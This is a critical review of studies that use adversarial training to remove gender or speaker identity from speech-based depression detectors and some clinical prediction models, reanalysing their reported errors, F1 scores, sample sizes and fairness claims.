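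With all inputs combined, the adversarial network has an MSE of 22.25, 8% lower than the 24.12 of the network without gender. Its MAE is a quarter of a point lower on the 24-point scale. It also has a lower MSE with each input used alone, except the transcript. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that adversarial learning improves severity estimation.

The other three networks that use gender had lower combined MSEs than the adversarial network. Giving the network each person's gender reduced the MSE to 20.06, and training it to predict gender reduced the MSE to 20.56. The MAEs of all four are within 0.02 of each other, so the adversarial network's lead on that measure is too small to be meaningful.

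Part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. The network without gender did slightly worse with all seven inputs than with the transcript alone, so it gained nothing from the other six. Every other design did better with all seven. If the fusion step in the network without gender had an unlucky training run, every comparison with its result of 24.12 overstates the improvement.

Comparing the adversarial network with the plain shared-and-private one is a better test of the adversary. The adversarial network has a lower MSE on five of the seven single inputs, but a higher MSE on the other two (COVAREP measurements and facial muscle movements) and on all inputs combined (22.25 against 21.01). If the adversary made no difference and each single input were a coin toss, the adversarial network would have the lower MSE on at least five of the seven about 23% of the time. This comparison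 still doesn't isolate the adversary, because the adversarial network also has the penalty.

### The network still uses gender

The adversary here receives only the output of the shared network, rather than the whole representation as in the standard method. Features from the men's and women's networks go straight into the estimate. Even if the shared network removed all information about gender from its output, the model would still use separate layers for men and women.

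Unlike a standard adversarial model, this one requires each new patient's gender as an input, because gender determines which branch is used. The combined representation of all seven inputs is built from the branches' gender-specific encodings, and no adversary receives it. The design is closer to two models that share some parts than to one model that doesn't use gender.

If the improvement over the network without gender is real, it is therefore evidence for modelling men and women separately. Qureshi and colleagues also present their results as support for using gender, and they take the adversarial network's low errors on formants, gaze, facial landmarks and head pose as a sign that depression affects these differently in men and women.

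None of the five networks is trained to remove gender from its whole representation, so the experiment doesn't directly test removal. The closest evidence suggests that removal doesn't improve accuracy, since the network that learned to predict gender had a lower combined MSE than the adversarial network. The results don't give separate errors for men and women, so they don't show who benefited. They also omit the adversary's accuracy, which would indicate whether even the shared network stopped encoding gender.

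### Could the differences be chance?

Qureshi and colleagues do not specify which interviews the table describes. They used the official split, in which the test interviews came without PHQ-8 scores, and chose the best version of each network on the 35 validation interviews. The table therefore probably reports errors on those same 35 interviews, minus any they discarded as incomplete. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) also reports validation results.

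Choosing and testing a network on the same interviews makes its errors look smaller than they would be on new people. This bias is greater for designs with more settings to try. Qureshi and colleagues searched extensively over their networks' settings and chose their version of L_diff after trying alternatives.

The sample is also small. If a model's errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of its MSE is roughly

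MSE × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people. For an MSE of 24, this is 5.7 with 35 interviews and 5.0 with the 47 in the official test set. The adversarial network's improvement over the network without gender is 1.87.

That comparison is too pessimistic, because both networks were tested on the same people. Someone who is hard to assess will tend to produce a large error in both, and this shared variation cancels out when one MSE is subtracted from the other. If the two networks' squared errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is about √(2(1 − r)) times the standard error of one MSE. With r = 0.9 and 35 interviews, the standard error of the difference is 2.6, which is still more than the improvement of 1.87. The correlation would have to be about 0.99 for that improvement to equal two standard errors, and about 0.94 for the larger improvement from adding gender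 as an input, 4.06, to do so.

A change in the estimate for one person could account for nearly all of the adversarial network's improvement. Over 35 interviews, lowering the mean squared error by 1.87 lowers the total squared error by about 65. If the estimate for one severely depressed person went from 12 points too low to 9 points too low, the total would fall by 144 − 81 = 63.

On each of the seven inputs, at least one of the four networks that use gender has a lower MSE than the one that doesn't. Qureshi and colleagues put most weight on this consistency, but it could also arise by chance, because four networks are being compared with one. If all five were equally good, at least one of the four would have a lower MSE than the fifth on a given input 80% of the time. This would happen on all seven inputs about 21% of the time if the inputs were independent.

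### Six inputs that barely beat a constant

*AVEC 2016* (2016), which describes the competition that used DAIC-WOZ, reports that predicting the average score for everyone gives a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 5.73 on the training and validation interviews combined. This is an MSE of about 33. By comparison, every input except the transcript gives an MSE above 41 in all five networks.

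The networks are not quite as bad as this suggests, because scores vary more in the validation interviews than in the training interviews. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* reports average training scores of 7.43 for women and 5.59 for men, with standard deviations of 6.12 and 4.72. Subtracting the training interviews' share from the combined figure shows that predicting the training average for every validation participant would give an MSE of about 45.

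If the table does describe the validation interviews, the adversarial network's three largest improvements on single inputs only brought it to about the accuracy of a constant guess. Compared with the network without gender, its error fell from 52.82 to 45.13 on facial landmarks, from 48.99 to 44.29 on head pose and from 47.26 to 44.41 on eye gaze. An encoder that had stopped responding to the face and gave everyone roughly the same score would have improved by the same amount. Edwards and Storkey warned about this kind of collapse, although ordinary protection against overfitting would have a similar effect. Only the transcript, alone or with the other inputs, clearly predicts severity in any of the five designs.

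The same averages limit how much a network could gain by learning only that women score higher. In the training set, predicting each gender's average instead of the overall average reduces the MSE by 0.41 × 0.59 × (7.43 − 5.59)², or about 0.8. Adding gender as an input reduced the combined MSE by five times as much. Gender may have changed how the network used the other inputs, but such a large improvement from one binary input could also be partly luck.

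### Other design choices matter more

The same group's earlier model for this task, described in *The Verbal and Non Verbal Signals of Depression* (Qureshi, Hasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2019), used the same seven inputs and added gender to most of the encoders and to the final network. With all of these combined, it had an RMSE of 4.14 and an MAE of 3.07. Its MSE was therefore about 17.1, lower than that of any of the five later networks.

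The two encoders for facial landmarks are more closely comparable, because neither the 2019 version nor the later no-gender version received gender. Both used the same 2,482 measurements at each moment and the same kind of recurrent network. The 2019 encoder had an MSE of 38.9 (an RMSE of 6.24), while the later one had an MSE of 52.82. The adversarial encoder's MSE was 45.13, which was better than the later version's but worse than the 2019 version's. If the evaluation interviews were the same, ordinary choices such as layer size changed the MSE nearly twice as much as the adversary and the separate branches did together.

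Rankings of inputs on the validation interviews can also change on new people. *Depression Severity Estimation from Multiple Modalities* (Stepanov, Ghosh and Lathuiliere, 2017) describes the system that won the 2017 competition, which the organisers judged on the secret test labels. Its best results on the validation interviews came from facial landmarks, with an MAE of 4.66, but its best results on the test interviews came from features of the speakers' turns in the transcript, with an MAE of 4.11 and an RMSE of 4.94 (an MSE of 24.4).

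### The same design with emotion in place of gender

The adversarial design came from the group's earlier work on depression and emotion. In *Improving Depression Level Estimation by Concurrently Learning Emotion Intensity*, Qureshi, Saha and colleagues trained networks to predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ transcripts and to predict the strength of six emotions from transcripts of online videos. They expected training on each task to improve predictions on the other, because people with depression often have difficulty regulating their emotions. In that study, the adversary was trained to identify which of the two tasks a transcript belonged to.

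The results come from a test set of 33 interviews with known scores, separate from the interviews used to choose the networks. A network that learned only to predict the PHQ-8 score had an RMSE of 4.90 and an MAE of 3.99. The table compares the plain and adversarial versions of the shared-and-private design. In the second row, the networks also learned to place each person in one of five severity bands.

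| Tasks | Plain RMSE | Adversarial RMSE | Plain MAE | Adversarial MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 score and emotion | 4.51 | 4.72 | 3.89 | 3.96 |
| PHQ-8 score, severity band and emotion | 4.56 | 4.61 | 3.79 | 3.69 |

The adversarial version did worse in three of the four comparisons. As in the gender study, models trained on two tasks together did better than models trained on one, but adding the adversary did not reliably improve on that. The differences are again small given the number of participants. In the plain network with the lowest RMSE, the six participants who scored 15 to 19 on the PHQ-8 account for 40% of the total squared error.

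Qureshi and colleagues had expected the adversarial version to perform better. They suggest that it works best when two tasks are closely related, whereas the interviews and videos differ in length and vocabulary. But in describing the method, they warn that it tends to perform poorly when the tasks are highly correlated, and they repeat this warning in the gender study. Estimating depression in men and estimating it in women are very closely related tasks, so the two explanations lead to opposite predictions for gender. The mixed results don't settle which is right.

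They also conclude that their models are not yet accurate enough to help a therapist make a diagnosis.

### Since 2021

A later paper, *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, includes an adversarial step to remove gender information, but only for detecting depression, not for estimating its severity.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DepFlow*, trained a speech encoder to place people in five bands of PHQ-8 severity, using gradient reversal against two adversaries. One was trained to identify the speaker and the other to recover what they said. The researchers wanted to produce artificial speech for training depression detectors. They evaluated the encoder on detecting depression, and it had an AUROC of 0.693.

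Adversarial training to remove speaker identity can also remove gender, because a representation with no information about who is speaking can't contain the speaker's gender. But each participant in DAIC-WOZ has only one PHQ-8 score, so such a representation couldn't contain information about severity either. The encoder must therefore keep some information about identity to be useful for predicting severity. In Li and colleagues' tests, a system that used the representation to decide whether two recordings came from the same speaker was wrong 35.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

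*Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* is closer in its aim, though it uses no adversary. Its linear model predicts PHQ-8 scores for the 107 training participants from 17 features of their speech, while keeping the distribution of predicted scores similar for women and men. The gap between the two distributions fell from 19.32 to 0.79 on the paper's distance measure. The paper doesn't report prediction error, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

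Researchers are still developing systems to estimate severity, such as *EviDep* (2026) and *SIGMA* (2026). To test the adversary directly, researchers could train one such system several times with an adversary on its whole representation and several times without, then compare the errors for women and men on interviews not used in training. If the squared errors of the two versions had a correlation of 0.9, detecting an improvement as small as 1.87 would take about 260 test interviews. E-DAIC's official test set has 56, and the entire dataset has only slightly more than 260.

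## Has it made detection of depression more accurate, and fairer to women and men?

Kim and colleagues added a gender adversary to three speech models, and the average F1 for detecting depression rose by 10 to 13 points out of 100. The evidence on fairness is much weaker. The gap between women and men barely changed, some of the published scores are inconsistent with each other, and the test set seems to include only about a dozen women.

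### Three speech models with a gender adversary

The three models are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Technology companies had already trained them on large collections of unlabelled speech, mostly by hiding parts of a recording and training the model to predict what was missing. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned them by continuing the training on a smaller set of ten-second segments from the E-DAIC interviews, each labelled according to whether the speaker was depressed. They fine-tuned each model with and without an adversary.

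| Model | Average F1 without adversary | With adversary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 57.19 | 67.46 | +10.27 |
| HuBERT | 54.74 | 68.03 | +13.29 |
| WavLM | 55.50 | 67.95 | +12.45 |

These scores are the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed classes. With the adversary, HuBERT scored 58.18 on the depressed class, so its F1 on the non-depressed class must have been 77.88. Of the 2,067 test segments, 624 come from depressed speakers. These figures imply that the model correctly identified about 416 of the depressed segments (67%) and misclassified about 390 of the other 1,443 as depressed (27%).

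This tests an adversary more directly than Qureshi and colleagues' experiment on severity, because these models have no separate branches for women and men. The improvement is similar in all three models, but they share one test set, so their results aren't independent. Kim and colleagues also give no scores from repeated training runs.

The test set is smaller than the number of segments suggests. It has 56 interviews averaging 37 segments each, and a model tends to get segments from the same person right or wrong together. If HuBERT misclassified all 37 segments of one depressed participant it had previously classified correctly, its average F1 would fall by about 2.4 points. Five such participants would account for nearly all of the 13-point gain. Kim and colleagues don't report results per interview, which would show how many people the model classified correctly. A clinician needs one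 answer per patient, and that answer could depend heavily on how the segments are combined.

### Post-traumatic stress disorder

Kim and colleagues also trained the models to detect post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Some of E-DAIC's participants were veterans, according to *SIGMA*. The table shows average F1 for men and women separately.

| Model | Men, without → with adversary | Women, without → with adversary | Gap, without → with adversary |
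|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 62.25 → 63.85 | 47.91 → 51.35 | 14.34 → 12.50 |
| HuBERT | 63.11 → 68.51 | 40.56 → 48.04 | 22.55 → 20.47 |
| WavLM | 60.12 → 60.52 | 29.52 → 48.54 | 30.60 → 11.98 |

The mean of the men's and women's scores rose by 2.5 points for wav2vec 2.0, 6.4 for HuBERT and 9.7 for WavLM. The gap between men and women narrowed by only about two points in the first two models but by nearly 19 in WavLM. Without the adversary, WavLM had almost completely failed to detect PTSD in women, with an F1 of 10.8 on the women's PTSD segments. With the adversary, that score rose to 41.9, in line with the other two models. The adversary may have helped WavLM avoid a bad solution, or the ordinary version may have had an unlucky run. Only repeated runs could show which.

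### The gap in detecting depression

For depression, the average F1 improved for both women and men, but the gap between them changed little, from 12.88 to 11.13 points in HuBERT and from 16.60 to 17.00 in WavLM. These figures give little support to Kim and colleagues' conclusion that their method "successfully mitigates gender-based performance disparities".

A later paper, *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (Shelke, Sneh and colleagues, 2025), cites improvements of over 13 points "in depression and PTSD detection" as evidence that such techniques reduce gender bias. But the 13-point improvement was in HuBERT's average F1 for depression alone, and a model can improve that much without becoming any fairer.

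The gap in average F1 is also a poor measure of fairness on this test set. A rule based only on gender, which called every woman depressed and every man not depressed, would have an average F1 of 42.4 for women and 44.8 for men. That gap of 2.4 points would make it look fairer than HuBERT or WavLM. Comparing error rates between women and men would reveal the bias, because the rule would detect every depressed woman and no depressed man.

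The same rule would have an average F1 of 73.2 on the whole test set, higher than any of the three models achieved with the adversary. The higher scores in Kim and colleagues' experiment are therefore not evidence that the models rely less on gender.

### Scores that cannot all be right

The published scores for depression are also inconsistent. For HuBERT with the adversary, the F1 on the depressed class is 33.68 for men and 48.63 for women, but 58.18 overall. WavLM's overall F1 on that class, 53.03, is also higher than its scores for both men and women. An overall F1 can't be higher than both if all the scores come from the same predictions.

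F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correctly flagged / (all flagged + all depressed)

The F1 for all patients is the sum of the women's and men's numerators divided by the sum of their denominators. This is a weighted average of the two groups' scores, so it lies between them. In the invented clinic, eight women are depressed and the model flags nine women, six of them correctly, so the women's F1 is 12/17, or 0.71. The men's is 6/11, or 0.55. For all 40 patients it is 18/28, or 0.64.

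Kim and colleagues report 316 depressed segments from women and 308 from men, which narrows the possible range further. With these counts, scores of 48.63 and 33.68 would put HuBERT's overall F1 on the depressed class between about 36 and 43, at least 15 points below the published figure.

The scores by gender might come from a separate training run, or from a different point in the same run. Averaging over several runs could also produce the mismatch, but only if the model scored higher on men than on women in some runs. If it scored higher on women in every run, the average overall score could not exceed the women's average of 48.63.

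The size of the improvement depends on whether the scores by gender or the overall scores are correct. If the scores by gender are correct and HuBERT's F1 on the non-depressed class is still 77.88, its average F1 would be at most about 60, and the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning would be less than 6 points instead of 13. If the overall scores are correct, the scores by gender and the gaps calculated from them come from a different set of predictions.

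Taken at face value, the women's score is poor. An F1 of 48.63 on these segments means that HuBERT caught between 32% and 44% of the segments from depressed women. Flagging segments by coin toss would give an F1 of about 60 for women, because so many of their segments come from depressed speakers. For men, it would give about 27, below HuBERT's 33.68. The women's higher F1 therefore doesn't mean that the model worked better for them.

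### About a dozen women

Men account for 79% of the test segments. Among the women's segments, 74% come from depressed speakers, compared with about 30% in the training data. A model that learned from the training data how common depression is among women would flag far too few of them in this test.

*Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of the 56 participants in the official test set are depressed. If everyone contributed a similar number of segments, Kim and colleagues' counts correspond to about 12 women, nine of them depressed, and 44 men, eight of them depressed, which matches the total of 17. The women's F1 on the non-depressed class, which makes up half of their average F1, would then depend on about three people.

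Such an imbalance in an official test set is surprising. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, say that their division of E-DAIC preserved the mix of ages, genders and PHQ-8 scores. In the whole dataset, Sadeghi and colleagues count 31 depressed participants among 105 women (30%) and 35 among 169 men (21%). Twelve women drawn at random from the 105 would include nine or more with depression less than once in a thousand draws.

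Errors in the gender labels are another possible explanation. Kim and colleagues' counts of training segments by gender don't add up, and they list 165 training interviews, while Ringeval and colleagues list 163. If some test speakers have the wrong gender label, the scores for women and men are wrong. Errors in the training labels would also have given the adversary misleading feedback.

The depression labels have known errors. E-DAIC originally marked 20 participants as not depressed although their PHQ-8 scores were above the cut-off, according to *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025). That is nearly a quarter of the 86 people who scored 10 or more. Sadeghi and colleagues' table includes 20 such people in its non-depressed group, so their count of 17 depressed test participants uses the uncorrected labels. The share of depressed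 segments in Kim and colleagues' test set is very close to 17 out of 56, which suggests they used the uncorrected labels too. If any of the 20 are in the test set, a model that correctly flagged them as depressed would be marked wrong.

Software also controlled Ellie in all the test interviews, whereas a person controlled her in some of the training interviews. This difference applied to both versions of each model, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but an adversary might have made the models less sensitive to it by reducing overfitting to the training recordings. The improvement would then have little to do with gender. Training the same models against an adversary that predicts randomly assigned groups would test this.

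Kim and colleagues' evidence that the models encode less information about gender is two t-SNE plots of wav2vec 2.0's representations. t-SNE draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, placing similar lists close together. After ordinary fine-tuning, the points form separate clusters for women and men. With the adversary they are more mixed, though Kim and colleagues note that some clustering remains. They did not train a new classifier to predict gender from the finished representations, which would have measured how much information was left. The groups can look well mixed on a flat map even when a classifier could still separate them using all 768 numbers in each representation.

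### An earlier detector on DAIC-WOZ

*Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* described a depression detector with a gender adversary a year before Kim and colleagues presented their study as the first of its kind. The earlier study used the 107 DAIC-WOZ training interviews, split into 16,906 utterances, with 88 acoustic measurements for each. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, transformed these measurements. It was trained to reconstruct them accurately while making depression easy to predict from the compressed version and gender hard to predict. A small second network then detected depression from the transformed measurements.

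The results are per participant, which makes them closer to clinical use than Kim and colleagues' results. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of depressed people the model flags and the share of other people it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. With the original measurements, balanced accuracy was 52.8% for women and 49.9% for men, and the model flagged only one woman and one man. After the transformation, the best version reached 65.4% for women and 63.0% for men. It flagged depressed women and depressed men at rates that differed by only 2.4 percentage points.

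That version used the ten transformed measurements most closely related to PHQ-8 scores. It was one of 13 combinations of the transformation with different sets of measurements, and the best of 13 will usually look better than it would on new people. In ten of the 13, the model flagged significantly more men than were actually depressed. The published test statistics make it possible to work out roughly how many people each version flagged:

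| Version | Women flagged, of 44 | Men flagged, of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| True number depressed | 17 (39%) | 14 (22%) |
| Original measurements | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| Transformed, ten most related to depression | 14 (32%) | 20 (32%) |
| Transformed, all 88 | 21 (48%) | 36 (57%) |
| Transformed, without the ten most related to gender | 25 (57%) | 49 (78%) |

The best version flagged almost exactly the same share of women and men. This is demographic parity, and training against an adversary that isn't given the true label encourages it. That version flagged fewer women than were depressed and more men than were depressed, although neither difference was statistically significant. The last version flagged more than three quarters of the men, about three and a half times as many as were depressed.

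The number of people flagged can change so much partly because the model flags a participant if it flags any one of their utterances. Participants averaged 158 utterances each, so if errors on different utterances were independent, a false alarm on one utterance in 400 would flag about a third of the people without depression. The original version's balanced accuracy was near 50% because it flagged almost nobody, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more people, which a lower threshold could have done without an adversary.

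The comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the autoencoder also learned to make depression easier to predict, and the original measurements had no such preparation. A fair comparison would use the same autoencoder without the penalty for revealing gender. Kim and colleagues' comparison is better in this respect because their baseline models had the same fine-tuning on depression labels.

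### Work since Kim and colleagues

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a gender adversary on new data. More recent adversarial detectors of depression, including those in *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026) and *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), are trained to hide the speaker's identity instead of their gender. Researchers who work on gender have mostly chosen other methods. Hu and colleagues correct for gender's influence after training, and *A gender-emotion interaction multi-task network for depression recognition via transformer-based multimodal fusion* describes a detector that models gender instead of hiding it.

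The most similar recent system is Shelke and colleagues' stress detector, which learns from recordings of people giving speeches. The network they call adversarial multiplies every part of the gradient for each update by a number between −1 and 1, to weaken or reverse changes that would make the detector treat women and men unequally. This network doesn't predict gender. Training also penalises differences in error rates directly.

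Shelke and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, and their results show how unstable fairness scores can be in small datasets. Using their own recordings of 94 men and 34 women, they compared the percentage of stressed men the model detected with the percentage of stressed women. The gap was 6.0 percentage points when the model adapted to each new task with one labelled example per class, 42.9 points with three and 1.2 points with five. With three examples, the standard deviation across runs was 33.7 points. They describe the fall from 6.0 to 1.2 as an 80% reduction but don't mention the 42.9-point gap with three examples.

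## What has it done in other speech and clinical models?

Researchers have also used adversaries to stop depression detectors from recognising individual speakers. Detection usually improved a little, even in a dataset that contains only women, where hiding gender could not have helped. In models for heart disease, COVID-19 and chest X-rays, adversaries often made error rates more alike across groups, usually with some loss of accuracy. The improvements in fairness were often smaller, or absent, at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

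### Hiding who is speaking

A depression detector can fit its training data by memorising speakers. Each participant in DAIC-WOZ has one recording and one label, so a network can match each voice to its label without detecting any symptoms. *Avoiding Dominance of Speaker Features in Speech-based Depression Detection* (Zuo and Mak, 2023) gives the extreme case of a training set with one depressed and one healthy speaker, where the detector is simply a speaker identifier. In the paper's tests, a detector did much better on new responses from its training speakers than on responses from speakers outside the training set.

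Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, added an adversary to DepAudioNet, the network Bailey and Plumbley had examined for gender bias. The adversary was trained to identify the speaker from among everyone in the training set. Ravi and colleagues tested three kinds of input on DAIC-WOZ and on CONVERGE, a large set of Mandarin interviews.

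| Dataset | Input | Average F1 without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Mel-spectrogram | 0.619 | 0.646 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Raw audio | 0.646 | 0.660 |
| DAIC-WOZ | wav2vec 2.0 features | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| CONVERGE | Mel-spectrogram | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| CONVERGE | Raw audio | 0.829 | 0.857 |
| CONVERGE | wav2vec 2.0 features | 0.912 | 0.915 |

F1 rose in all six comparisons, though the smallest gain, from 0.912 to 0.915, was not statistically significant.

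CONVERGE comes from a genetic study of depression that recruited only women, to make the sample genetically more uniform. A model trained on it cannot use gender as a shortcut, so the gains from adversarial training must have another explanation. The adversary may have made it harder for the model to memorise the training speakers, which could also explain the improvement from Kim and colleagues' gender adversary. CONVERGE is also the stronger test of the two, because Ravi and colleagues evaluated on 507 women instead of 35 people, and the labels come from diagnostic interviews instead of a questionnaire.

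Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023), in *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, let the adversarial weight differ between layers. They expected layers to differ in how much they encode about the speaker, so they tried giving the early layers, which extract features from the sound, between 0.1 and 10 times the weight of the later ones. A ratio of five gave the highest F1. Their main network was ECAPA-TDNN, a design that works well for recognising speakers. The validation set has 12 depressed people and 23 others, so the published F1 scores for each class reveal how many people each version got right:

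| Version | Average F1 | Depressed people found, of 12 | False alarms, of 23 | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.633 | 7 | 7 | 42.3% |
| Same weight in every layer | 0.709 | 7 | 4 | 9.4% |
| Five times more weight in early layers | 0.735 | 7 | 3 | 4.7% |

All versions correctly identified the same number of depressed people. The improvement came entirely from four fewer false alarms, and the increase from 0.709 to 0.735 reflects a difference of one person. Wang and colleagues chose the weights by trial and reported results on the validation interviews, which favours versions with more settings to try.

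In the last version, the adversary's weight λ in the early layers was 0.00004, 75 times smaller than the 0.003 used in every layer of the uniform version. Only the ratio between early and late layers was higher. Stronger adversarial pressure on the early layers therefore can't explain why the last version did better.

Ravi and colleagues also gave the adversarial loss very small weights. For raw audio from DAIC-WOZ, the weight λ was one millionth. An adversary guessing at random among 107 speakers has a loss of about 4.7, so the penalty at the start of training was about 150,000 times smaller than a typical depression loss of 0.7.

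The published formulas suggest a possible reason. Wang and colleagues' update rule moves every weight, including those of the speaker classifier, in the direction that raises the speaker loss. Gradient reversal would prevent this. If the code follows the published rule, the adversary learns to predict the wrong speaker, which can raise its loss without removing speaker information from the representation. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so only a very small λ would then keep the speaker loss from outweighing the depression loss. Ravi and colleagues' formula, a single total of the form L_Y − λL_A, has the same problem unless the adversary has a separate update.

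### Did the detectors stop recognising speakers?

Speaker identification accuracy fell from 42.3% to 4.7%, close to the roughly 0.9% expected from guessing, but this drop may overstate how much identity information was removed. Wang and colleagues trained their speaker classifier on representations from the network without an adversary, then applied it to the other networks. Two networks can encode the same information differently, so a classifier trained on one may fail on the other even if both reveal identity equally well. A fair test needs a *probe*, a new classifier trained on the finished representation being tested.

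The results for DepAudioNet, also tested in the study, are another reason for doubt. Its average F1 rose from 0.626 to 0.709, while speaker identification fell only from 10.0% to 8.1%. Such a small loss of identity information is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

Reyner-Fuentes, Rituerto-González and Peláez-Moreno (2024) trained a probe in *Machine Unlearning for Speaker-Agnostic Detection of Gender-Based Violence Condition in Speech*. Their model uses one-second segments of speech to predict whether a woman has experienced gender-based violence. The data came from 39 survivors and 39 other women of similar ages. They trained the adversary to identify speakers while the encoder was frozen, then trained the encoder against it in two steps.

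After unlearning, the probe still identified the right speaker for 66.7% of segments, compared with 1.3% by chance. Reyner-Fuentes and colleagues compare this with 91.3% before unlearning, but that figure comes from an encoder trained specifically to identify speakers. An encoder trained to detect violence without an adversary might also have scored below 91.3%, so the adversary may account for only part of the difference.

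The share of women classified correctly rose from 60.3% (47 of 78) to 64.1% (50 of 78). An earlier model by the same group, without an adversary, had reached 73.1%, although the group does not consider the two designs directly comparable. All the speakers were women, as in CONVERGE, so the change did not come from hiding gender.

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* varied how many speakers the training and test sets shared while keeping the training set size fixed, which separates the effect of familiar voices from the effect of extra data. It tested three architectures, with and without an adversary. Models that detected depression well also recognised speakers well, and the paper concludes that signals of depression and speaker identity remain tightly coupled in current speech representations.

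### The same goal without an adversary

Zuo and Mak considered adversarial training too unstable and used an autoencoder instead, in which an encoder compresses each spoken response and a decoder reconstructs it. The decoder also receives the speaker's identity, so the compressed version doesn't have to contain that information, and a narrow middle layer leaves little room for it. A classifier detects depression from the compressed version but cannot influence how the encoder compresses the response.

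Over 20 runs, the average F1 was 0.805 on the DAIC-WOZ validation interviews and 0.601 on the test interviews. The same autoencoder scored only slightly lower without being given the speaker's identity (0.787 and 0.560), while a plain classifier scored 0.710 and 0.500. When Zuo and Mak also trained the encoder on the depression loss, as most detectors do, the scores fell to 0.662 and 0.480, and the representations of different speakers moved further apart.

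The plain classifier, which was not trained to hide the speaker's identity, scored 0.710 on the validation interviews, higher than the 0.692 of Ravi and colleagues' best adversarial version. Zuo and Mak attribute this result to having a similar number of training examples from each speaker. The large drop from validation to test is also a reason for caution about the adversarial detectors, because neither Ravi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report results on the DAIC-WOZ test interviews.

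A 2024 follow-up by Zuo, Mak and Tu, *Promoting Independence of Depression and Speaker Features for Speaker Disentanglement*, added a penalty on the conditional mutual information I(Y; U | Z), where U is the speaker. This quantity measures how much knowing the speaker would improve a prediction of depression that already uses Z. With mel-spectrogram features, the penalty raised the average F1 on the validation interviews from 0.73 to 0.76.

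Independence from the speaker probably did not cause this gain. Each DAIC-WOZ speaker has only one depression label, so the speaker's identity determines the label. The penalty then equals H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about depression that remains once Z is known. Minimising it makes Z a better predictor of depression, which the ordinary depression loss already does.

### Risk of heart disease

*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues, 2018) was an early clinical use of adversarial training. Its model predicted heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease using the records of 250,509 Stanford patients, 3,388 of whom had such an event. Doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs based partly on such predictions, so errors lead to missed or unnecessary treatment.

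The model received race, gender and age as inputs, and its adversary received the predicted risk and the true outcome. The aim was therefore equalized odds, not the removal of all gender information from the model. Pfohl and colleagues argue that demographic parity is of little use for clinical risk prediction, because it can stop a model from using relevant clinical features that differ between groups.

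Each attribute had its own model. The table shows how much error rates varied between groups at the treatment threshold of 7.5% risk, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The AUROC without an adversary was 0.773.

| Attribute | AUROC with adversary | Variation in miss rates, without → with | Variation in false positive rates, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.742 | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.451 → 0.563 |
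| Gender | 0.743 | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.477 → 0.231 |
| Age | 0.694 | 0.347 → 0.043 | 0.927 → 0.522 |

Training against gender made miss rates almost identical for women and men. The ratio between their false positive rates fell from between two and three (the exact figure depends on the formula for the standard deviation) to about one and a half. Training against race increased the variation in false positive rates. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that patients of unknown race distorted the training. These patients' predicted risks had been clearly lower than everyone else's, and the adversary brought them closer to the rest but disrupted the agreement between the other groups.

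The ordinary model ranked women and men about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.769. The model trained with the gender adversary had equal error rates for the two genders at one threshold, but it ranked both less well, and men worse than women, with AUROCs of 0.749 for women and 0.731 for men.

Accuracy fell most when the protected attribute was age, probably because age predicts events so strongly. About 4% of patients over 75 had an event, compared with 0.6% of those aged 40 to 55. The size of the losses also reflects how Pfohl and colleagues selected models. They kept the version with the most similar predictions across groups, provided its validation AUROC was above 0.7.

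They report that calibration also improved, because the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) fell from 0.0143 to 0.0138 with the gender adversary. But predicting the average risk of 1.35% for everyone would score about 0.0133, better than any of their models. The drop may only mean that the predictions moved closer to the average.

### COVID-19 screening

Researchers at Oxford trained networks to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, which are available sooner than laboratory test results for the virus. Normal ranges for many blood tests differ between women and men. In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) report that a network given only these measurements could identify gender with an AUROC of 0.910.

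One COVID-19 study used gradient reversal to protect privacy, training against three adversaries at once, for age, gender and ethnicity, each reduced to two categories. The AUROC for COVID-19 fell only from 0.862 to 0.855. At three outside hospital groups, it fell by 0.004 to 0.010.

Rohanian and colleagues then used classifiers, called "attackers", to try to recover each attribute from the network's representation. They did the same to another network, which was trained without demographic labels but with small disturbances to its representation. The table gives the attackers' AUROCs.

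| Attribute | Ordinary network | Trained to hide the attributes | Trained with disturbances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.813 | 0.574 | 0.472 |
| Gender | 0.693 | 0.457 | 0.519 |
| Ethnicity | 0.627 | 0.511 | 0.487 |

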